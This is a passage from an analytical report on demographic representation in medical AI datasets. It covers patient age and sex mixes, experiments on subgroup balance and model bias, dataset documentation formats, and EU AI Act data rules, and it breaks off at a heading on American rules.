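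HealthBench's users are simulated, so it avoids this kind of selection, but someone still had to decide whose problems to include. Rajkomar and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label its questions and those of three other test sets, and a simpler rule-based program for two more. Among the 3,692 HealthBench conversations that seemed to come from consumers, 8.4% concerned the asker's child, 2.0% a parent, 0.6% a partner and 4.6% someone else. The total, 15.6%, is encouragingly close to the one in seven symptom questions that Copilot's users asked for dependents, though the two studies define their categories differently.

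Old people appear much less often. Only 70 of the 3,692 conversations, or 1.9%, clearly concerned someone aged 65 or over. The true share may be higher, because the labelling model classed another 88% as concerning adults of unspecified age. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with 98.6% of the age labels and 92.3% of the labels for whose health the question concerned. Two doctors also checked a sample, but they rated the labels for risk, purpose and topic, so their approval is little evidence that the age labels are accurate.

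Across all six test sets, 861 questions (4.6%) concerned people aged 65 or over. This percentage overstates how well the sets represent older people, because 659 of those questions came from two sets of synthetic case studies about sleep and fitness data from wearable devices. The researchers split each sleep case into three questions and each fitness case into five, so the 659 questions cover only 189 cases. Without the two wearable sets, people aged 65 or over account for 202 of 15,436 questions, or 1.3%.

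A model's ranking can depend on the test set. Yan and colleagues compared four models on HealthBench and LiveMedBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on HealthBench with 52%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked third with 35%. On LiveMedBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first with 17.0%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 16.1%. The two tests differ in their questions, languages and grading criteria, so these scores can't show whether the mix of patients changed the ranking.

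### What the curators were trying to achieve

Dataset builders can reasonably answer much of this criticism. Patients wrote to a doctor for medical help, not to train a chatbot, and removing too much personal information is safer for them than removing too little. Many datasets would not exist if their builders had to obtain a representative sample first. An incomplete archive may still be far more useful than the few hundred conversations that researchers had before.

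Cost explains some of the filtering. Liu and colleagues paid annotators $50 an hour and asked them to spend about five minutes on each conversation. Two people labelled each of the 1,000 test conversations, which comes to roughly $8,300, not counting the work of resolving disagreements. At that rate, labelling 100,000 conversations would have cost more than $800,000. The team instead wrote a program to label the remaining 16,864, and experts judged it about 97% accurate on a sample. On a small budget, it is sensible to discard conversations that are expensive to label or unlikely to improve a model much.

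Cost is a weak reason not to describe the patients. A short program can count the ages and sexes that a platform has already recorded, and counting the cases that each filter removes takes little more work. Labelling proxy questions is harder, but a team could read a random sample of 400 conversations. If two readers each spent five minutes on every conversation, this would take about 67 hours in total and cost around $3,300 at MedDG's rates.

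### Many specialties, few kinds of patient

Dataset builders often present coverage of many specialties as a strength. Zeng and colleagues list 172 specialties for the Chinese part of MedDialog and 96 for the English part. Specialties are easy to count because platforms already sort consultations by department. For *RealMedDial*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected 2,637 conversations from short videos and recorded the department, disease, symptoms and details of the doctor. They list no patient details in their summary of what they recorded.

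Covering more specialties brings in some missing patients. A dataset without obstetrics will have few questions about pregnancy, and one without paediatrics will have few babies. But a department's specialty doesn't determine how old its patients are. On a platform with young users, the cardiology department may get most of its questions from 30-year-olds with palpitations and few from 80-year-olds with heart failure.

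Among the datasets that report ages, broad disease coverage does not guarantee a balanced range of ages. LCMDC's triage sets cover 14 departments and 120 disease categories, yet most users in the original collection were aged 10 to 30. The 450-case test set has 50 cases in each of nine categories, including lung cancer, glaucoma and chronic lung disease, which mostly affect older people. Only nine of its patients are aged 75 or over.

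*Citrus* (2025), a paper on a medical language model from JD Health, describes a test set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions covering 15 specialties and ages from 0 to 90. About 83% of the cases fall in the 21–40 age group, and 58% are male. *Citrus* defends this mix as typical of online consultations, in which caregivers usually ask on behalf of children and old people. The recorded ages may be those of the caregivers, in which case the figures don't describe the patients. If they are the patients' ages, only about 166 questions cover everyone under 21 or over 40, an average of 11 per specialty.

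## Whether the make-up of the data decides which patients are served well

A model trained on few older patients may serve older patients badly, depending on how much it can learn about them from younger patients' cases. Researchers can test this by training the same model several times, keeping the number of cases fixed and changing only which patients they come from. They have done this mostly with medical images, because image collections often record each patient's age and sex.

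### Changing the mix on purpose

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models to recognise 14 chest diseases from X-rays. Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Each disease appeared equally often in men and women, so differences in how common it was could not explain the results. The team repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits.

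Models trained on X-rays from only one sex did worse on the other. Average performance for a sex was also significantly lower when a quarter of the training images came from that sex than when half did. The balanced models did about as well for each sex as models trained only on that sex. The researchers found the same tendency in a second X-ray collection and with three types of neural network.

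Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, turned such results into a formula for the error in each subgroup:

error in the group ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

n_g is the number of training cases from the group, and n is the total number of training cases. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own cases can reduce, and the second is the part that anyone's cases can reduce. The exponents p and q set how quickly each part shrinks, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is. The mix of patients in the data makes no difference if σ is zero, and cases from outside the group don't help if τ is zero.

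Rolf and colleagues estimated these values for five datasets. In one, a model distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. The error was the chance that it rated a random benign lesion as more suspicious than a random malignant one. For patients aged 55 and over, σ was 0.61, p was 0.20, and τ and δ were practically zero. For younger patients, σ was 0.26, p was 0.13, τ was 0.61 and q was 0.30. Photographs of older patients therefore helped the model with younger patients, but apparently not the other way round.

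Suppose that the same values held for patients above and below 60 in a consultation dataset. Haodf's share of patients aged 60 or over is 9.2%, so a dataset of 4,000 cases with the same mix would include 368 of them. Their error would be 0.61² × 368^(−0.20), or about 11.4%. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Training set | Patients aged 60 or over | Error for them | Error for younger patients |
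|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 cases, Haodf's mix | 368 | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| 4,000 cases, census mix | 748 | 9.9% | 5.5% |
| 4,000 cases, half and half | 2,000 | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| 40,000 cases, Haodf's mix | 3,680 | 7.2% | 3.3% |

Moving from Haodf's mix to an even split would cut the older patients' error by 3.3 percentage points and raise the younger patients' error by only 0.2 points. Collecting ten times as many cases with the same skewed mix would reduce the error for both groups, but it would not remove the bias from a prevalence estimate. Error also falls slowly as cases are added. With an exponent of 0.20, halving the older patients' error takes 32 times as many older patients.

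The formula also suggests that a developer who cares only about the average patient should usually over-represent small groups, because the model improves most from a group's first cases. If two groups differ only in size, each group's best share of the training data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(1 + p). People aged 60 or over make up 18.7% of China's population, so their best training share would be about 23% if p is 0.2 and 27% if p is 0.5.

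These figures show the shape of the relationship better than its size. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading their estimates literally, since quite different values can fit the same data. They also tried using small pilot samples of book reviews to plan a larger collection. Across ten pilots, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%, so a developer with only one pilot sample could easily be misled about the right mix.

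Reweighting the training cases takes less work than collecting new ones. In the image experiments, it helped most when a group was very small, but it helped less than starting with a good mix of groups. It made predictions worse for the book reviews.

### When balance makes little difference

More recent experiments have had less consistent results. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that had already learned a task and trained them further on versions of a dataset in which a subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays, the share of older patients did not affect accuracy for them. But on photographs of skin lesions, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training had included no images from that source.

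Differences in how the model represented the subgroups internally predicted which ones would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Three common explanations did not reliably predict this: being rare in the original training data, having poor results at the start, and having an unusual proportion of ill patients.

A neural network turns each case into a long list of numbers before it gives an answer. Alloula and colleagues compared these numbers for patients in two groups who had the same diagnosis. Their measure, total variation distance, is 0 if the two groups' numbers are distributed identically and 1 if they don't overlap. They proved that, when only the model's last layer is retrained, changing the mix of groups in the training data can alter a group's accuracy by at most twice this distance plus the change in overall accuracy. If the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy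 doesn't change, the limit is 4 percentage points.

An experiment in which a model classified handwritten digits as odd or even illustrates the idea. Training the model on only red digits only slightly worsened its results on green ones, because colour is irrelevant to the task, whereas training it on only low digits made its results on high ones much worse, because it had to recognise each digit to classify it.

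If this carries over to consultations, a dataset with enough 30-year-olds with itchy rashes would probably not need many 50-year-olds with them. Fever in a newborn is different, because the same description calls for much more urgent advice than it would in an adult. The share of newborns in the data would therefore matter a great deal for questions about fever and perhaps very little for questions about nappy rash.

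The results on chest X-rays seem to conflict with those of Larrazabal and colleagues, but the models had different starting points. Larrazabal and colleagues started with a network trained on everyday photographs, so when they trained a model only on men's X-rays, its training data included none from women. Most of Alloula and colleagues' models had already been trained on X-rays from a mixed group of patients. When they trained models from scratch instead, the effects of the patient mix were up to ten times as large. They also tested two radiology models, each already trained on more than a million images. When they trained these further, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by image type raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 or 3 points.

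Comparing each group's size with its scores, without changing the mix of patients in the data, gives much weaker evidence. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models performed best for patients aged 40 to 64 in all three collections studied, and worse for younger and older patients, who were less common. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports the opposite for PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, where patients over 65 were the largest age group but never had the best scores. *PiCME* (2025) found that models predicting deaths in hospital performed better for women, although there were fewer of them, but worse for patients under 25. A model may perform badly for a small group because it has seen few such patients or because their illnesses are harder to recognise, and only an experiment can show which.

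### Nine small language models

The closest experiment on language models in medicine compares whole collections of text. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) built HC4, a collection of about 89 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from journal articles, abstracts, clinical guidelines and similar sources. They trained GPT-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on HC4 and on equally large samples of two general collections drawn mainly from the web, SlimPajama and FineWeb. This produced nine models whose training texts were known.

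To test the models, the researchers took exam questions about patients in pain and cut each question off after the first mention of pain. They added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed" and measured how likely the model was to continue with each of nine opioids, a class of strong painkillers. They then compared versions that described the patient as a child, a young adult, middle-aged or elderly with a version that gave no age.

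Their score is the number of opioids that became significantly more likely minus the number that became significantly less likely. It can therefore range from −9 to +9. Subtracting their published counts for the oldest and youngest patients gives:

| Patient and training text | GPT-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly, HC4 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Elderly, SlimPajama | +3 | 0 | +5 |
| Child, HC4 | +5 | +5 | +3 |
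| Child, SlimPajama | +1 | +2 | +2 |

All three models trained on HC4 became less likely to give elderly patients opioids, while none of those trained on SlimPajama did. The training text evidently affected how the models treated age. However, HC4 differs from web text in subject, style and other ways, so the experiment can't show that the number of older patients in the text caused the change. HC4's listed sources also don't include a consultation archive.

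The results also depended on the type of model. When the patient was described as American Indian or Alaska Native, the GPT-2 model trained on FineWeb became less likely to name any of the nine opioids, while the Llama-3 model trained on the same text became more likely to name eight of them. Even with a perfect table of the patients in FineWeb, a developer could not have predicted this difference.

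The scores also don't show whether a prescription was right, because the test has no correct answers to compare with. Fewer opioids could be safer for a frail patient or could leave them in pain. The models were also tiny, with 124 to 179 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and they gave poor medical answers. When asked to continue the case of a man with chest pain, one prescribed an antibiotic and another a heart-lung transplant. Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of the sensitivity to patients' details to disappear in larger models, but they didn't have the computing power to check.

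### Scores for children and older patients

Tests of finished models can show which patients get worse answers, whatever the cause. Bahaj, Fadi and colleagues (2025), in *PediatricsMQA*, assembled 3,417 multiple-choice text questions about children, from before birth to age 18, and another 2,067 about medical images. They compared the scores of seven language models on the text questions with scores on MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions:

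| Model | PediatricsMQA | MedQA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | 79.8% | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.6% | 79.0% | −8.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.1% | 74.7% | −8.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.9% | 59.3% | −2.4 |
| Llama-Medx | 50.4% | 61.0% | −10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 44.9% | −6.3 |
| MedAlpaca | 31.1% | 41.7% | −10.7 |

Every model scored lower on the questions about children. Bahaj and colleagues present this as evidence of age bias, but the two sets contain different questions, and the paediatric ones may be harder. A fairer comparison would pair each question about a child with an equally difficult one about an adult.

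In their abstract, Bahaj and colleagues also report "dramatic performance drops in younger cohorts", but their detailed results don't support this well. On the text questions, they found no consistent trend from newborns to teenagers. On the image questions, models generally did better with newborns and infants than with teenagers. The models are at least a generation behind current ones, so the scores are best used to compare kinds of questions.

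Children are scarce in the usual tests, so a separate test is worthwhile even if its results are hard to interpret. *What About the Children?*, an earlier paper from the same group, examined how far common medical question sets under-represent children. *PediaBench* (2024) supplies 5,749 paediatric questions in Chinese, partly from licensing exams, and reports results for 20 models. But exam questions already include the relevant facts, so neither set tests whether a model would ask a parent how old the baby is.

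For older patients, the clearest results come from hospital records. *EarlyDx* (2026) tests whether models can work out the diagnoses of adults admitted through an American emergency department. Accuracy fell steadily with age in three models, measured by F1, which combines the share of correct diagnoses found with the share of suggested diagnoses that are correct:

| Model | Youngest group | Oldest group | Relative fall |
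|---|---|---|---|
| Trained further on these records | 0.802 | 0.718 | 10% |
| Nemotron, a general model | 0.492 | 0.346 | 30% |
| OpenBio, a medical model | 0.246 | 0.157 | 36% |

Older patients often have several illnesses at once, which gives a model more chances to miss a diagnosis. This could explain why even models that were not trained on these records did worse on older patients. The first model's performance fell proportionally less, which is consistent with relevant training helping older patients, but the three models differ in too many other ways to prove it.

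Performance gaps between age groups also vary with the task. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which tests decisions in mental healthcare, models were most accurate at diagnosis and triage when the patient was 18 to 33. *LMOD+* (2025) found no consistent difference by age or sex when models diagnosed eye diseases from images.

Some subgroups are too small to test. *DIYHealth Suite* (2026) compares results for people managing their health at home. On one measure for kidney disease, patients under 18 scored 72 and those 65 or over scored 62, but the younger group had only seven cases. The paper rightly calls the result unstable, but concludes that its model performs consistently across different users. HealthBench similarly has too few patients aged 65 or over.

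### Same illness, different description

A model can also treat two patients differently when their symptoms are identical. Researchers test for this by changing a detail that should not affect the answer, such as the patient's race or income, and keeping the rest of the case the same. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this with 1.7 million model outputs in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) changed the writing style of patients' messages instead. Both found unequal treatment, but neither traced it to the mix of patients in a dataset.

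Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, started with 801 exam cases in which race, sex and income should not change the diagnosis. They wrote six versions of each, describing the patient as white, Black, male, female, rich or poor. GPT-4.1, the least biased of the five models they compared, was over 10 percentage points more accurate for the privileged groups. The gap for the most biased model was over 28 points.

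However, these versions include background descriptions that a language model wrote to provoke mistakes. A second model checked whether they did, and the first could retry up to twice. On an older test that only swapped the patient's sex or race, GPT-4o had gaps of 1.5 points by sex and 4.2 by race, compared with 14.1 and 18.7 on the new test. The larger gaps show how much wording designed to cause errors can affect a model, while the smaller ones are probably closer to what an average patient would experience. Even a 4-point gap would be serious in a service with millions of users.

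A model that serves poor or Black patients worse may have been trained on too few of them, but it could also have learned a prejudice from doctors' notes or a stereotype from fiction. Adding more patients from the same sources might reinforce either one.

Models can also exaggerate real differences between groups. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked an open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, to invent patients with multiple sclerosis. It made 94% of them female, although women are about 76% of American patients. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98% and 64%. A model trained on a dataset with the correct proportion of women might therefore still not produce that proportion.

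Ahsan and colleagues then located the part of the network that carries the patient's sex. They copied the internal signal for "male" into a middle layer, and when they at least doubled its strength, every invented patient became a man. This shows where the model stores the association, but finding out which training texts produced it would require changing the texts and retraining the model.

Consultation archives could be used for a version of these tests that none of these papers describes. A researcher could take a real message about chest pain and change only who is asking, so that "I" becomes "my father". If the model then became less likely to recommend an ambulance, that would suggest a problem with how it handles questions asked on someone else's behalf, which tables of patients' age and sex would not reveal.

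### How much a large model depends on one archive

Developers of large general models can reasonably object that one archive full of young adults should hardly matter, because their models also learn medicine from textbooks, journals, guidelines and much of the web. If the 3.4 million Chinese conversations in MedDialog average 300 tokens each, they contain about a billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 627 billion in the full SlimPajama collection. A model trained on thousands of other documents about heart failure does not need data from Haodf to learn that the disease is common in old age.

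Some evidence suggests that the make-up of the data matters less than the overall strength of the model. Alloula and colleagues found that balancing by sex or race had little effect on models that had already seen a million images. In PediatricsMQA, the difference between the best general model and MedAlpaca, a small model trained for medicine, was 42 points, while the largest gap between child and general questions within any one model was 11 points. A hospital choosing between those two models would help children far more by picking the stronger one than by correcting the weaker one's training mix.

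But data from many sources can still be unbalanced. Bahaj and colleagues cite research on conditions in which children bear nearly 60% of the disease burden but are the focus of only about 12% of drug trials. A model trained on every journal would still have much less material on treating children than on treating adults. The falling scores in *EarlyDx* also show that a general model can do worse with older patients, whatever the reason.

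The objection is weakest when developers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on a smaller dataset to give it a particular skill or manner. The new training data may then consist of only a few thousand consultations. If nearly all of them concern healthy young adults, the model could learn to reassure people and recommend rest, and do so even for an 80-year-old with the same complaint. It might retain the information that the symptom is dangerous in old age but mention it less often.

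Fine-tuning a model on data from a particular group does not always make it work better for that group. *Population Fidelity* (2026) tested whether training models on German or Mexican material made their survey answers more like those of Germans or Mexicans. Within each target country, the fit improved in only 18 of 48 comparisons. In *Demographic-Aware Transfer Learning for Sleep Stage Classification in Clinical Polysomnography* (2026), fine-tuning on one subgroup's sleep recordings helped in most cases but made results worse for women with severe sleep apnoea. Neither study involved medical advice, but both give reason to test a fine-tuned model on the group it is meant to help.

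No published experiment seems to have settled the question for consultation datasets. Researchers would need to fine-tune one language model on several versions of the same archive that differ only in the patients' ages, then score each resulting model's advice for each age group. Alloula and colleagues leave the design of fine-tuning mixes for large language models to future work. The experiment looks affordable. A team could make five versions of a 10,000-case dataset, with patients over 60 making up 0% to 50% of the cases, and test each resulting model on 500 older and 500 younger patients. If the scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, 500 cases would give each group's average to within about 2 points. Repeating the training a few times would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

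### One set of scores, two winners

Even if the training mix turned out not to matter, the mix of patients in a test could still decide which model a buyer chooses. Suppose that two models have the following average scores out of 100 for the quality of their advice. The scores and the clinic's patients are invented, while the platform's age shares are Haodf's:

| Age of patient | Model A | Model B | Share on the platform | Share in the clinic |
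|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 70 | 66 | 25.3% | 10% |
| 20–39 | 74 | 68 | 45.6% | 15% |
| 40–59 | 66 | 68 | 19.9% | 30% |
| 60 and over | 54 | 66 | 9.2% | 45% |
| **Average, platform's patients** | **69.6** | **67.3** | | |
| **Average, clinic's patients** | **62.2** | **66.9** | | |

Weighting Model A's scores by the platform's age shares gives 0.253 × 70 + 0.456 × 74 + 0.199 × 66 + 0.092 × 54 ≈ 69.6. Model A scores 2.2 points higher than the other model on the platform and 4.7 points lower in the clinic, although both models' answers are unchanged. If the younger age groups kept the same proportions relative to one another as on Haodf, the two models would tie when patients aged 60 or over made up about 24% of the total.

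A leaderboard that published only the platform average would lead the clinic to choose the wrong model. If it published the four separate scores, the clinic could apply its own weights. But a test of 1,000 cases with the platform's mix would include only 92 patients aged 60 or over, so each model's score for them would have a margin of error of about 5 points. And if the platform's older users mostly ask about mild complaints, Model B's score of 66 may not apply to the clinic's patients.

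The clinic may also care about the lowest score for any age group, which is 54 for Model A and 66 for Model B. A buyer who wants no age group to get poor advice would therefore choose Model B for either population. A company whose chatbot mainly serves young parents could still reasonably prefer Model A, as long as it told older users, and sons and daughters asking on their behalf, that the advice was less reliable for people over 60.

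## Documentation standards, their use and the law

Dataset documentation is a structured account of how a dataset was made, whom it covers, what it lacks and which uses suit it. For example, a company needs to know how few patients over 60 its data include before it can warn users of that age about weaker advice. Researchers have proposed several standard formats for this documentation since 2018.

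### What the formats ask for

Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the best-known format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from the electronics industry, where a sheet of specifications accompanies each component. The creators of a dataset answer 56 questions in seven groups: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The answers help others choose suitable data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that answering the questions should help creators anticipate ethical problems.

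The Healthsheet, which a team at Google Research published in 2022, adapts the Datasheet to health data and has 83 questions. It adds questions about the number of people in the data, the criteria for including them, the languages researchers used with them and the steps taken against re-identification. These questions suit a study with enrolled participants but are harder to answer for a consultation archive, because nobody recruited the patients and one patient may account for ten records.

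A non-profit group modelled the Dataset Nutrition Label on food labels. The group asks 51 questions and presents the answers on a website as an interactive summary with icons. Unlike the other formats, the label records who wrote the documentation and how well they knew the dataset. This is useful for scraped data, because the people who scraped it may know little about how patients reached the platform.

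The Data Card, also from Google Research, has 15 themes and covers individual fields in the most detail. It has entries for statistics on each field and for the treatment of outliers. A Data Card for a consultation dataset would therefore show the age distribution if the records include ages, whereas a Datasheet could describe the ages in one vague sentence.

Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, compared these four formats with a fifth that they call Accountability Documentation, a set of three documents modelled on the records that software teams keep. They split each template into distinct pieces of information, such as who funded the dataset, and found 138 across the five. The splitting took judgement, so another team might arrive at somewhat different totals. Heinke and colleagues also searched for datasets that people had documented in each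 format:

| Format | Distinct items | Items in no other format | Completed documents found | Of these, for health datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 47 | 1 | 176 | 11 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 43 | 14 | 24 | 4 |
| Accountability Documentation | 49 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthsheet | 67 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Data Card | 53 | 28 | 55 | 1 |

Of the 138 items, 76 appear in only one format, so the choice of format determines much of what readers learn. The Datasheet and the Healthsheet are the most similar, since the Healthsheet includes all but one of the Datasheet's items.

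All five formats are for human readers, whereas Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is for software. A Croissant file lists a dataset's name, licence and files, and the fields in each record with their types. Programs can use these files to load the data, or to search thousands of datasets for those with a field for age. Hugging Face generates them automatically for many datasets. Since 2025, the machine learning conference NeurIPS has required one with each new dataset submitted to its datasets track.

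Croissant's responsible AI extension adds fields for data collection, missing data, known biases, limitations and suitable uses. A program can check that the biases field is filled in, but an entry of "none known" would pass. Generating these entries automatically is also little help, because no one can tell from the files alone that the parents of the sickest newborns went straight to a hospital instead of consulting online.

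### The STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together, an international programme based in Birmingham, England, set out what people should disclose about a health dataset but did not prescribe a layout. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to its 29 recommendations (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*).

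The work started with a review of earlier guidance, *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* (Arora, Alderman and colleagues, 2023), which screened 10,646 records and found 30 relevant ones. The organisers drafted items from these records and a survey of experts. They then used the Delphi method, in which a panel votes on proposals, comments on them and votes again on revised versions. The first online round had 194 participants and the second had 106. A third round, with 71 participants, covered one late item. A group of 26 people met in Birmingham for two days in June 2023, removed three items and added one.

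The large online panel had less influence than its size suggests. The online vote could remove an item only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item reached that threshold. At the meeting, an item needed 70% of the votes to stay. The 26 people at the meeting therefore largely decided the final list, though they had seen the earlier votes and comments.

Eighteen of the recommendations are for the people who build datasets:

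- Six concern the dataset and its origin: a plain-language summary, access, purpose and funding, where the data came from and what people were told about their use, how the builders sampled them, and changes over time.
- Three concern the people in it: which groups are present or missing, how the builders recorded each characteristic, and which groups are at risk of worse health.
- Six concern limitations: general sources of error, changes made to the data, missing values, bias from measurement or processing, exclusion during collection, and bias in labels.
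- Three concern governance: permissions and privacy, the involvement of patients, and any earlier assessments of bias or impact.

Some of these recommendations fit consultation data well. Builders should report the share of "unknown" values and say who supplied each characteristic, ideally the person concerned. When someone asks on a patient's behalf, the asker supplies the patient's age, so careful documentation would distinguish the asker from the patient, although no recommendation mentions askers. If publishing a characteristic for each person could identify or endanger someone, builders should publish totals instead, as MidMed's team could have done with patients' ages.

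The other 11 recommendations are for people who develop or test AI with the data. They should obtain documentation for every dataset and decide in advance which groups might get worse results. They should give reasons for believing that the data represent the product's intended patients, report results for each group with the uncertainty, and look for gaps in groups they hadn't thought of. They should also disclose how they used characteristics such as sex, and whether they adjusted the model to change how results differ between groups. They should report the data's limitations, any mismatch between the dataset's purpose and the product's, and the findings of earlier assessments. They also need a plan for the risks that remain.

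Alderman and colleagues separated the two lists because bias is hard to define without a particular use in mind. An archive's builders can report that 9% of its patients are 60 or over, but only a product's developer knows whether that is enough for the people it will serve.

Even together, the five formats don't cover everything on the first list. Heinke and colleagues split its recommendations into 51 items and found 29 of them in the Healthsheet and 16 in the Data Card. Thirteen appear in none of the formats. These include the builders' competing interests, attempts to reduce bias, and bias introduced by labelling. Authors can add missing items to a Healthsheet, but its template has no questions about them.

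### Few health datasets have one

Heinke and colleagues found completed documents for 254 datasets, of which at most 18 were health datasets. They looked at papers that cited each format, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and followed other leads. Of the 1,332 papers they could analyse that cited the Datasheet, they identified only 64 that contained or mentioned a completed one.

The study appeared in May 2026, but its citation search covered papers only up to 18 March 2024, and its GitHub search took place in September 2024. The citation search kept only English-language journal articles available through one university's library. This excluded conference papers, where machine learning researchers publish many datasets. Heinke and colleagues left out machine-readable formats and Hugging Face's dataset cards, such as MedDialog's half-empty one, and could not see companies' unpublished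 documents.

The true total must therefore be well above 254. The finding about health datasets seems more robust, because medical researchers publish mainly in journals, which the search covered best. The practice could be common only if the search missed a very large number of documents.

The team also surveyed 29 people between July and September 2024. Five produced health data, 14 used them to develop AI and ten did both. Twenty-seven had heard of the Datasheet and 17 had prepared or used one. Each participant assessed a randomly assigned format. Those who used data rated the format useful or very useful in 37 of 45 assessments. Those who produced data were less enthusiastic about preparing the documentation. They answered "neutral" in ten of 24 assessments and "difficult" in six, the two most common answers. Users of several formats wanted more on demographics, missing data and bias.

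Heinke and colleagues rightly treat their results as exploratory. Between 4 and 11 people assessed each format, too few to rank the formats. They recruited participants partly at meetings about health data and AI, so the sample probably contained a higher proportion of enthusiasts than the field as a whole.

Preparing one Healthsheet, for a diabetes dataset called AI-READI, involved more than 15 people and took over two months. That dataset combines many kinds of measurement, so a collection of text messages should need less work. That time may also include a lot of waiting for replies.

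### Does documentation change what developers do?

In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it for a task. The 11 who also received a Datasheet opened it and raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

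This is encouraging evidence that a Datasheet helps people notice problems. But the engineers had the document in front of them, were working on a short exercise and knew that a researcher was listening, whereas an engineer with a deadline may never open it. The experiment also measured only what people said about the data, so it can't show whether their models would have been better for anyone.

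The people who write the documents may benefit less than the format's creators hoped. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from the Datasheet about their own data. The participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI and often struggled to judge what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. A team building a consultation dataset might write "patients from 31 regions" and not think to mention that parents wrote many of the messages.

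A better test for consultation data would be to give two groups of developers the same archive, but only one group a table of patients' ages and a count of proxy questions, and record who tests their model separately on older patients. If 30% did so without this information and 60% with it, the study would need about 42 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly four times as many as Boyd had, but a company or university could still afford it.

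### European rules on training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these recommendations legal duties for developers of "high-risk" systems. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These standards depend on the system's purpose and the people it is intended to be used on. Developers must also examine the data for bias, identify gaps, and keep track of where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. A separate annex requires technical documentation and mentions datasheets.

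Under the Act, then, whether data are representative depends on the target population. To satisfy Article 10, a developer who used MedDialog for a triage system would have to show that the data suit the patients the system will sort. Citing the dataset's millions of conversations would not be enough, and suitability is difficult to show if nobody knows the ages of the patients in the dataset.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, they will apply to a list of sensitive uses, including emergency triage of patients, from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2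 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. One reason for the delays was a lack of technical standards, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. Developers therefore still lack an agreed test of when data are sufficiently representative.

Medical devices might leave this part of the Act before the duties begin. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach but gave medical devices only a more limited way to avoid overlapping rules, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate reform of medical device law that could go further. The association of German testing organisations warned in September 2026 that this reform could take medical devices out of the Act, according to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR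 and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal.

Other critics think the Act still demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to excessive requirements for high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The two complaints are compatible, since a delay postpones patients' protection without reducing companies' duties.

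Companies have a lighter duty for general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots. Since August 2025, companies that release new ones in Europe have had to publish a summary of the content used for training, and companies with older models have until August 2027 to do so. The summary names major sources and describes the rest in general terms. It doesn't have to include counts of patients by age or sex, and it might not name a consultation archive that makes up a tiny fraction of the training text.

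The European Health Data Space, a 2025 law on sharing health records, will add a quality label for datasets that national bodies make available to researchers and companies. The label covers documentation, technical quality and coverage, including how well a sample represents its population. It is mandatory for datasets that received public funding and voluntary for others. Most of the rules on this kind of sharing apply from March 2029.

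### American rules

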